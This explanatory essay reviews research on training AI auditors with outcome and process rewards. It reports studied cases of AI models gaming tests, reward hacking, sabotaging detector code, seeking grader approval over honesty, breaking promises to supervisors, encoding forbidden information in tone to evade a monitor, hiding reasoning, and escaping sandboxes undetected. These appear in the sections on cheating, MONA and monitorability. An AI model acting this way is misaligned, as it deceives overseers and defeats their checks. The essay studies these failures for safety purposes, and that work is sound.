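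DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If three of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about 1.29 standard deviations above the group's average and each wrong one about 0.77 below it. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely and everything in the wrong ones less likely. Checking therefore becomes more common if it appears more often in right attempts than in wrong ones. Checking that doesn't affect whether the answer is right appears about equally often in both, so on average training neither encourages nor removes it.

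Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, showed that a model's existing habits affect how much it improves with training. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. After the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its sums and back out of dead ends, while Llama rarely did. When the researchers first trained Llama on examples of these habits, it then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers also worked if they contained the habits, but meaningless filler of the same length didn't help.

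The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) expresses the importance of the starting point as a formula. Suppose a habit appears in a share π of attempts, and those attempts score Ā above the group's average. Each batch of training then changes the habit's weight, on a logarithmic scale, by:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here κη is a constant that depends on the training setup, and π is the share of attempts that include checking. If attempts with checking score g standard deviations above attempts without it, they score (1 − π)g above the group's average, because the group includes some attempts that check. A habit found in 20% of attempts is therefore reinforced in proportion to 0.2 × 0.8g = 0.16g, and one found in 1% in proportion to 0.01 × 0.99g, or about 0.01g, so the rarer habit at first grows 16 times more slowly. A habit that never appears is not reinforced, however useful it would be.

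### Reflection that rarely changes the answer

A model can write more checks without catching more mistakes. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. They marked every point where a solution reached an answer, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the text, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

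These figures make reflection look less useful than it was. If most first answers are right, a careful check should confirm most of them, just as a careful auditor approves most successors when defects are rare. The share of wrong answers the model corrected matters more. When Kang and colleagues stopped the model Qwen3-8B at about its first answer, it scored 80.9% on average, compared with 84.7% when they let it finish. Continuing therefore corrected about a fifth of the wrong answers, net of any right answers it changed to wrong ones. The discerning auditor in the earlier example caught four-fifths of the defects, but it only had to reject a faulty successor, while Qwen also had to find the right answer.

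The amount of reflection also poorly matched the need for it, since the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that models wrote about as much after a first step that was already enough to give the right answer as after a wrong one, and that a wrong first step usually led to a wrong final answer.

Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The smaller model's first answers became 7.7 points more accurate, while the benefit of reflection grew by 0.1 points. For the larger model, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. So outcome rewards seem to have made these models better at solving problems but hardly any better at correcting finished answers. The rewards may still have taught some checking, because a model can check its intermediate steps before answering, and this method counts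 such checks as part of solving the problem.

Imitation did no better at teaching models to correct mistakes. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on solutions to the same 6,000 problems, varying the share of solutions that included a corrected mistake from none to all. The chance that a model would follow a wrong answer with a right one stayed at around 4 to 6%. An auditor that learned from its predecessors' logs might likewise pick up their style without getting better at finding defects. But all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones may make better use of reflection.

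### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A reflection can leave the answer unchanged because the answer was right, or because the model would have kept it regardless. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked at this dependence more directly. Their first measure, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning short at each point and makes the model answer immediately:

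CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(pₖ, p_T), summed over k = 1 to T

T is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the reasoning. The model's original answer has probability pₖ after the first k tokens and p_T after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal and at most 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose the reasoning has four tokens, and the probability of the final answer is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 after the model reads each one in turn. The four divergences are about 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so the CIR is 0.30. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token onwards, the CIR is 0, which means the model had settled on its answer before it wrote the reasoning.

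The second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), concerns whether anyone else could follow the reasoning to the answer. After deleting the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, Yu and colleagues gave the rest to another language model, once with the question and once without:

SR = 1 if the other model gives the same answer both times, and 0 if it doesn't

Suppose a problem asks for a grid of numbers to be flipped and cropped. A reader who hasn't seen the question can find the answer if the reasoning includes the grid after each operation, but not if it includes only a plan to apply the operations in order. The measure is lenient, since the reasoning can skip steps and still pass.

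Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, with 20,000 examples of each and rewards based on final answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

The results varied with the model. A version half the size ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. A version with 7 billion parameters generally improved in SR, but its CIR stayed near zero on some tasks. The most extreme case was Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a grid-based logic puzzle. By the end of training, the model's entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

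#### Why the reasoning stopped mattering

The researchers suspected that the models could solve many of these puzzles without any written reasoning, so they trained new copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these copies scored about 5 points higher on average than those trained to reason. On the other tasks, the copies trained to reason scored 18 points higher. The reward did not favor keeping reasoning that the model didn't need.

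Yu and colleagues found two remedies. One was to train the model on a few worked solutions before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, they collected reasoning from a stronger model, o3-mini, and trained Qwen on it without including the final answers. These were the average results after reinforcement learning:

| Worked solutions used | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
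| None | about 0.05 | under 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.50 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at around 30% without the worked solutions and reached 50 to 63% with the larger sets. The model evidently could use this kind of reasoning but was unlikely to find it by trial and error. That fits the Beam formula, in which a very rare habit hardly grows.

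The other remedy was to add CIR or SR to the reward. Adding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could cheat on SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the gains remained when the researchers removed any paraphrase of the question. A model can also game CIR by becoming worse at answering early. The extra rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve. A reward that depends on the reasoning as well as the answer is also no longer outcome-only, and begins to resemble process supervision.

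### How far the comparison with audits goes

A model writes a reasoning trace while working out its own answer, whereas an auditor examines something that another agent built. Selection based only on results treats the trace and the audit alike. If one makes no difference to the result, selection creates no pressure to improve it, and little pressure to remove it unless it uses up something that the score counts. The placeholder in the futoshiki puzzles shows how little of a trace can be left by the end.

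These measures can mislead when applied to auditors. Suppose an auditor is 95% sure that a successor is sound before it runs its checks, and 99% sure afterwards. The divergence between these probabilities is only about 0.01, so the checks look unimportant. If the successor is defective and the same checks reduce the chance of approval from 95% to 10%, the divergence is about 0.62. A careful auditor would therefore get a very low CIR on sound successors, and a researcher who measured only those would wrongly conclude that its checks don't affect its decisions.

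Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found that auditor models trained under two simple rewards learned to manufacture alarming findings or to describe conclusions they hadn't established.

### Siding with the grader

An auditor may check carefully because it is trying to find defects or because it expects someone to grade the audit. The two motives produce the same audits as long as a competent grader reviews them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, and separates the two motives by changing that belief.

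The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The graders and the leadership had to disagree because a model that learned only what graders like might generalize that preference to everyone else. The researchers then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

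Højmark and colleagues tried this on versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing, and 24% if it had learned that they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a test where models could falsify regulatory reports.

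The late version already broke the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so learning that graders wanted completion barely changed its behaviour. Learning that they wanted honesty made it far more honest. The researchers also tested harmless choices of style across 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed graders over users, leadership and an invented European law, while their preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

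Outcome rewards may not make every model seek reward. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. Olmo 3's developers have published versions from before and after this kind of training. The study was a project for a short course, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3.

The danger is that an auditor's care depends on whether it expects a grade. Suppose it catches 80% of defects when it expects its verdict to be scored and 6% when it doesn't. If it expects a score 90% of the time in tests but 30% in use, it will catch about 73% of defects in tests and 28% in use. More training of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix this because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what its grader wants gets a high reward, so training has nothing to penalise.

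The best counterargument is that a reward-seeking auditor is still useful while it is being graded. If the grader detects missed defects, looking for defects is the obvious way to earn reward. A grader could plausibly detect defects that cause crashes, but it is much less likely to detect one that causes a password leak discovered a year later.

### Why varied training could make this worse

Developers often train on more varied tasks so that a model won't rely on tricks that work in only one place, but seeking reward works nearly everywhere. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

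The Beam formula gives a rough idea of why. Suppose a model uses a local trick in 10% of its attempts at one type of task and thinks about its grader in 1% of its attempts at every type, and that both help equally when they occur. With five types of task, the local trick gets a push in only a fifth of the training, so its average push is proportional to 2%, twice that of thinking about the grader. With 20 types, it falls to 0.5%, half that of thinking about the grader. The two are equal at ten types. If thinking about the grader were ten times rarer, they would be equal at 100 types.

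An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, found that the rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to dominate. The boundary at which it began to dominate was close to a straight line on log-log axes.

Variety should strengthen honest checking against local tricks in the same way, because a general habit of looking for mistakes also helps with many kinds of task. But variety doesn't favour either of two general strategies that earn the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the related argument that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that do well in training, and isn't specially favoured. Which of them a model ends up with may depend largely on how common each was to begin with.

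### What models learn from cheating

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A program that steers a boat in circles to collect points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A model that doesn't fake its test results because it expects graders to notice is seeking reward, but it behaves as its developers intended.

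Outcome rewards can teach reward hacking even when the checker never makes a mistake. Tan (2026) trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves mathematically that a program meets its specification (*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*). The average reward for verified programs rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but many specifications left out part of the intended task, and the models had learned to exploit the gaps. After Tan filtered out the weak tasks and let models revise their work using the verifier's feedback, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, a smaller gain, though probably much less of it came from exploiting gaps.

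Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it cheats. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training programme that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to those tests. For example, it cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

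When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it also tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Such a detector is a tool for auditing models, so learning to cheat on ordinary coding tasks had made the model a less honest auditor, even though nobody had trained it to audit badly. The researchers had chosen vulnerable tasks and told the model how to cheat, so the 12% isn't an estimate for ordinary models. Still, the result means that rewards for an agent's other work can affect how honestly it audits.

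Anthropic tested several remedies. Ordinary safety training based on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training was more effective, and so was preventing the cheating. Another remedy, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. This reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, even though the model still cheated almost every time. Højmark and colleagues caution that inoculation prompting can still have undesirable effects elsewhere. An auditor that learned to treat empty audits as acceptable might also be less likely to sabotage other work, but it would still produce empty audits.

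### When outcome rewards produce real checking

In the successful cases, the model needed the check to get the right answer and already checked some of the time. Countdown met both conditions for Qwen, since a player can't tell a solution from a near miss without adding up the numbers. Hard mathematics problems apparently did too. When Yu and colleagues trained a model on the most difficult level of a standard set, its accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, its CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and its SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The 45-point gain in accuracy was below the 50-point threshold they found on the puzzles, so that threshold isn't a general law. The need for reasoning probably matters more than the exact size of the gain.

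Auditing meets the first condition only occasionally. When 5% of successors are defective, an auditor that checks perfectly is right only 5 percentage points more often than one that approves everything. Sound successors also teach a model very little about checking under GRPO. If all eight attempts at an audit approve a sound successor, they get the same reward, so training doesn't favor any attempt over the others.

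A model that rarely checks will learn slowly even from defective successors. Suppose it runs a useful check in 1% of its attempts, the check always finds the defect, and the model approves everything otherwise. The chance that at least one of eight attempts on a successor includes the check is about 8%. If 5% of successors are defective, only about one successor in 260 would produce any reward signal in favour of checking. If the model initially checked in 20% of its attempts, this would rise to about one in 24. Keeping the 1% rate but making half of all successors defective would raise it to about one in 26. A few dozen good examples of auditing might therefore help about as much as a tenfold increase in defects, provided the model learned to run the checks and not just describe them.

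## Process supervision and what the supervisor cannot see

If results rarely reward a useful check, process supervision can reward the check itself, but it depends on a supervisor who can tell a good check from a bad one.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, define the two kinds of supervision by the data that each provides. An attempt has H steps, and at step h the agent is in situation sₕ and takes action aₕ. Outcome supervision gives one reward, R, for the whole attempt:

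(s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H, R)

Process supervision gives a reward after every step:

(s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, a₂, r₂, …, s_H, a_H, r_H)

In this definition the step rewards add up to R, so process supervision reveals where the total came from without changing it.

Suppose an auditor examines a successor whose login code has changed. The successor is sound, and the auditor approves it after three checks. A supervisor might reward the steps like this:

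| What the auditor does | What it writes | Reward for the action | Reward for the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the changed files | "The login code changed, so passwords are the main risk." | 1 | 1 |
| Runs the successor's own 40 tests | "All pass, so passwords are safe." | 0 | 0 |
| Logs in with a dummy password and searches the logs for it | "One more test for completeness." | 1 | 0 |
| Approves | "The dummy password isn't in any log." | 1 | 1 |

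Running the 40 tests and drawing a conclusion from them earn no reward here, because none of the tests involves a password. Outcome supervision gives the whole transcript a reward of 1 because the approval was right. The auditor would get the same reward if it skipped the dummy password. If the successor crashed a week later because of an unrelated fault, the reward would be 0, and training would discourage the password check along with everything else in the transcript.

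The step rewards in the table don't add up to the outcome reward, because this supervisor rewards the password check even when it doesn't change the verdict. Most people who propose process supervision for audits want it because it can reward such checks, but Jia and colleagues' definition requires the step rewards to add up to the outcome reward.

The last two columns also differ from each other. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for monitors, which may review an agent's actions (its tool calls and outputs), its written reasoning, or both. A log of actions can't show that the verdict depended on them, so rewarding actions alone could produce auditors that run every test and approve regardless of the results. Written reasoning is the auditor's own account of how it reached the verdict, and it may be inaccurate. In the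 example, the most useful check came with the dullest explanation. A supervisor who rewarded only explanations would teach the auditor to write better ones, whether or not it ran the checks.

### The first comparisons

The early experiments used mathematics, where people can agree on whether a step is right. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on school word problems. For process supervision, the model imitated solutions written by people. For outcome supervision, it started from five examples, wrote its own solutions and learned from those with the right final answer. Human raters then looked for faulty steps in solutions with correct final answers.

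The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model, which score solutions so that the system can pick the best of 96. One learned from human labels on each step, and the other only from whether the final answer was right.

| Training | How the system picked a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
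| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Final answers only | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | The same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Final answers were about equally good under both kinds of supervision. Outcome supervision needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds, but it produced worse reasoning. One solution found the right number of face masks after stating that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day". The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The 19.8% fault rate would be 7.9% if a fault counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

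The last row of the table is the best evidence for learning from outcomes. The model in that row was trained without human labels on steps, yet its reasoning was nearly as sound as that of the models trained with them. The outcome-trained reward model had in effect learned to judge steps. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer.

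They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer. In audits, faulty reasoning usually leads to the right verdict, because most successors are sound and approving them is correct even if the auditor checked nothing. If a reward model were trained on verdicts, most of the empty audits in its training data would be labelled correct, so the training would do little to teach it what a good check looks like.

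*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, in most cases stopping at the first wrong step. The researchers trained only reward models, and did not use these labels to train the model that wrote the solutions. They tested the reward models by best-of-N selection, in which the solution-writing model produces N solutions, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and a program checks the final answer. The step-trained reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

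With this selection, the system solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems. The step-trained reward model beat the outcome-trained one at every number of solutions tested, and its lead grew as that number increased. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 solutions for each, the step-trained model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

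The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on a smaller scale. Human labels were too expensive, so they used the large step-trained reward model instead. It labelled the same solutions either step by step or as a whole, and a third set of labels came from checking final answers. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The large model's labels on whole solutions also beat final-answer checks, since it could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning.

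Lightman and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Uesato and colleagues to the amount of supervision. In their data, a few step labels worked about as well as many outcome labels, and step labels did better only when there were more of them. They could also make labelling about 2.6 times more efficient by mostly choosing wrong solutions that a reward model scored highly.

Replacing human labellers with a strong model would make process supervision of audits affordable. But auditors trained this way would inherit the model's blind spots. For example, a model that doesn't classify password leaks as dangerous won't reward an auditor for looking for them.

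### When step rewards made the reasoning worse

Gaming would be most likely when a model is trained to maximise step scores, which Lightman and colleagues didn't do. Palandye, Glick and Kaul did this in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) with a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They also tried outcome rewards and mixtures of the two. GPT-4o judged errors in the reasoning on a sample of 45 problems.

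| Reward | Correct answers, full test | Valid reasoning, 45 problems | Steps matching the reference, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 84% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 77% |

Training on step rewards alone produced the most correct answers, about ten points more than training on outcome rewards alone. Palandye and colleagues conclude that step rewards also made the reasoning more valid, but in their own measurements the model trained only on steps had the least valid reasoning of the three. Its solutions also deviated most from the reference length, and it repeated steps, went off topic and contradicted itself. It had the lowest share of matching steps, even though that was what its reward measured.

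Part of this may come from the sample. A third of the 45 problems needed six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test, so the sample may have shown a weakness on long problems that the reward hid on short ones. Each result also comes from a single training run. Another mixture, with only 10% of the weight on steps, got 49.3% of answers right, less than outcome rewards alone. Nobody knows whether a second run would show the same dip.

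The most promising result is that a small outcome reward appears to have improved the reasoning. Putting ten per cent of the weight on final answers nearly tripled the share of valid reasoning and lowered accuracy by under three points. If this holds up, the practical question for auditors is how to combine outcome and step rewards, since rewarding steps alone can reward work that makes no progress toward an answer.

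### Why outcomes could be enough in theory

Process supervision is expensive, and Jia and colleagues argue that its advantage may come from poor algorithms more than from any lack of information in outcomes. Their method first finds the step rewards that best explain the totals, by least squares, and then trains on those estimates as if someone had provided them. For any way of behaving, the error in its estimated average reward is at most about:

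H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|ℛ|/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of recorded attempts, |ℛ| is the number of candidate reward rules, one of which must be correct, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the target behaviour takes that action in that situation to how often the recorded attempts do.

Surprisingly, C concerns single steps. Suppose a thorough audit needs five unusual checks, and the recorded auditors run each of them independently in 10% of audits. All five appear together in only one audit in 100,000, but if each check can be considered separately, C is only 10, and learning the value of the full set takes far fewer records than its rarity suggests. Longer attempts still need more data. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the required records by eight, which is still far slower than the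 exponential growth people had feared.

Coverage is the weak point for auditors. If the recorded auditors run the password check in 1% of audits and the careful auditor always runs it, C is at least 100, and the guarantee needs at least 100 times as many records as it would with perfect coverage. If nobody has ever run the check, C is infinite and there is no guarantee. The Beam formula showed the same problem in training, which can't reinforce a habit that never appears.

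The theorem helps least with language models, the kind of agent that would do the audits, because they make coverage worse. The theorem treats two situations as the same if the same things can happen next, whatever led up to them. But a language model's situation includes everything it has read and written so far, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that single-step coverage then becomes essentially the same as coverage of whole attempts. For such an auditor, the five unusual checks bring C back up to 100,000.

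*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that choose what to try. Its algorithm favours behaviour that could still turn out to be excellent given the evidence so far, which leads it to try new things. When some spread of experience could cover all the relevant behaviour reasonably well, learning from outcome rewards takes only modestly more data than learning from step rewards. But the paper also gives a two-step problem where the gap is exponential. If d is the number of features that determine the reward, the number of attempts needed grows with d² under step rewards, but at least as fast as e^(cd), for some constant c, under outcome rewards.

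Process supervision doesn't automatically solve the coverage problem either, because a supervisor who only labels an auditor's steps can't reward a check that never occurs. The auditor has to be shown the check, as Uesato and colleagues' model was shown human solutions. Both theorems also concern the total reward. If that total depends only on whether the verdict is right, an auditor that learns to maximise it efficiently still gets no credit for a password check on a sound successor.

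### Approval before results

A different argument for supervising steps is that an auditor may influence its later results. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to remove the incentive to do this. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of:

reward now + expected later rewards

MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement:

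reward now + overseer's approval of the action

The overseer can approve a step because it seems likely to be useful much later, but the approval must not depend on the actual outcome. The agent can therefore learn long plans, provided the overseer understands why each step is useful.

Suppose an auditor writes tests and later gets a reward equal to the fraction that the successor passes. An overseer scores thorough tests 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the successor passes 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the later reward to the overseer's score, so it favours the trivial tests (0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8) over the thorough ones (0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5). MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's score alone, so it favours the thorough tests.

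Farquhar and colleagues' first experiment closely resembles this. A model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task, and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but deliberately not for how much of the task they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct and very easy to pass, followed by code that didn't solve the task. Its measured reward rose while its performance on hidden tests was poor. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. Both methods used the same scores, and all ten runs of each are in the published results. (The researchers had to tell the model to be a bad programmer so that it had something left to learn, and this may have affected what it tried.)

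In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. Cash flow gave the right decision 70% of the time, while nationality gave it every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never triggered the monitor, but it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for applicants of some nationalities and then used the tone to decide. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this model's decisions changed but the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

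The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block it, and MONA agents didn't. But when the overseer's approvals were very unreliable, the agent needed to plan further ahead to complete the task at all.

A limitation of MONA is that an overseer can't approve a brilliant step whose value it doesn't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37, which expert Go players found baffling at first and later admired. An auditor trained with MONA would not learn strange checks that catch defects for reasons nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025, and recommended better monitoring first.

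Process supervision also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. An auditor can still write a single test that looks thorough but isn't, if the overseer can't tell the difference. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge, and "run the full security suite" may be too large.

The approval also has to stay independent of results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the copy's score as the approval. The trained model soon learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary. This rules out approving an audit check because a later trial run of the successor went well.

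### Rewarding length and form

A step-level score combines many judgements into one number, and the auditor can exploit whichever rule combines them. Suppose the rule is the share of good steps, as in Palandye and colleagues' reward before the length penalty. An audit with three good steps out of five scores 0.60. If the auditor adds ten trivial but correct steps, such as confirming that a file exists, the score rises to 13/15, or 0.87, though the audit catches nothing more.

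Multiplying the steps' probabilities of being correct, as Lightman and colleagues did, has the opposite fault. Five easy steps that are each 99% likely to be correct score 0.95, while thirty difficult steps at 98% each score 0.55. An auditor therefore scores highest by checking as little as possible, and only where it can't go wrong. The rule works in mathematics because a solution that stops early has no answer, but an audit can stop at any time and still give a verdict.

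Human labellers encountered a version of this problem while Lightman and colleagues were collecting data. In an early phase, the labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a randomly chosen positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps, which "said reasonable things but made frustratingly slow progress". This happened without anyone gaming the process, because a solution could continue through acceptable steps while making little progress.

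Rewarding good explanations may lead an AI system to give less accurate answers. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) discusses this risk in debates between AI systems. If a system recognises patterns better than it can explain them, training it to persuade a judge may push it towards the answer that is easiest to defend, even when it has a more accurate one. An auditor could likewise learn to ignore a reliable hunch about a successor and instead report a minor fault that it can document.

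### Reasoning the supervisor can't read

All of this assumes that the supervisor can see the steps, which is becoming less true for written reasoning. Optimising what a model writes about its reasoning can make the writing less honest, because a model penalised for mentioning a shortcut can stop mentioning it and keep using it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists this pressure from monitors among several threats to readable reasoning, citing Baker and colleagues (2025). Developers may also let the reasoning affect the grade by accident. Even if they grade only the final output, training on it can change the reasoning, because the same model produces both. The paper adds rewards that don't match what the designers wanted as a further cause.

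The loan experiment suggests that the direct penalty for mentioning nationality may matter less than it seems. Farquhar and colleagues once reversed it by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still didn't mention it and still hid it in the tone, so removing the penalty would not have made this model's reasoning honest. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to discuss nationality before training.

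Recent models also need to write down less of their working. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening. According to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

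An auditor with this ability could examine a small successor, reach a verdict and only then write the reasoning that earns the step rewards. AISI also found that recent models are better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when asked, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It is unknown how often models do this without being asked.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing it out. Some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but the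 researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more capable. If so, a supervisor can't avoid the problem just by leaving the reasoning out of the reward, because better pretraining alone makes models less dependent on written reasoning.

A supervisor that can't see a model's reasoning can fall back on watching its actions, but this has limits too. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. ifeng Tech reports that in the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of all episodes, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all episodes. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most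 complicated actions.

For audits, these results favour supervising actions over supervising reasoning, though less strongly than one might hope. An auditor can't do a password check by reasoning alone, because it has to read the logs, so the most important checks should leave a record. But the auditor can now choose which checks to run and decide what their results mean without the supervisor seeing how.

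### What makes a check good

Even a supervisor that could see everything, including the auditor's unwritten reasoning, would still have to decide which steps deserve a reward, and this is harder for audits than for mathematics. Uesato and colleagues could ask their raters to find the first step that was false or had to be undone before the solution could succeed. The laziest audits have no such step. Every statement in them may be true, and the fault is a check that the auditor never ran. To notice the omission, a supervisor has to know which checks the auditor should have run.

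Even when the auditor does run a check, its value depends on the circumstances. Suppose, as before, that a missed defect loses 20 points and a wrongful rejection loses 5, so the auditor should reject when the chance of a defect is above 20%. A check catches 80% of defects and wrongly flags 2% of sound successors. If 5% of successors are defective, approving all of them without the check loses an average of 1 point per successor. Rejecting the successors it flags reduces the average loss to about 0.3 points, a saving of about 0.7 points before counting the computing time the check uses.

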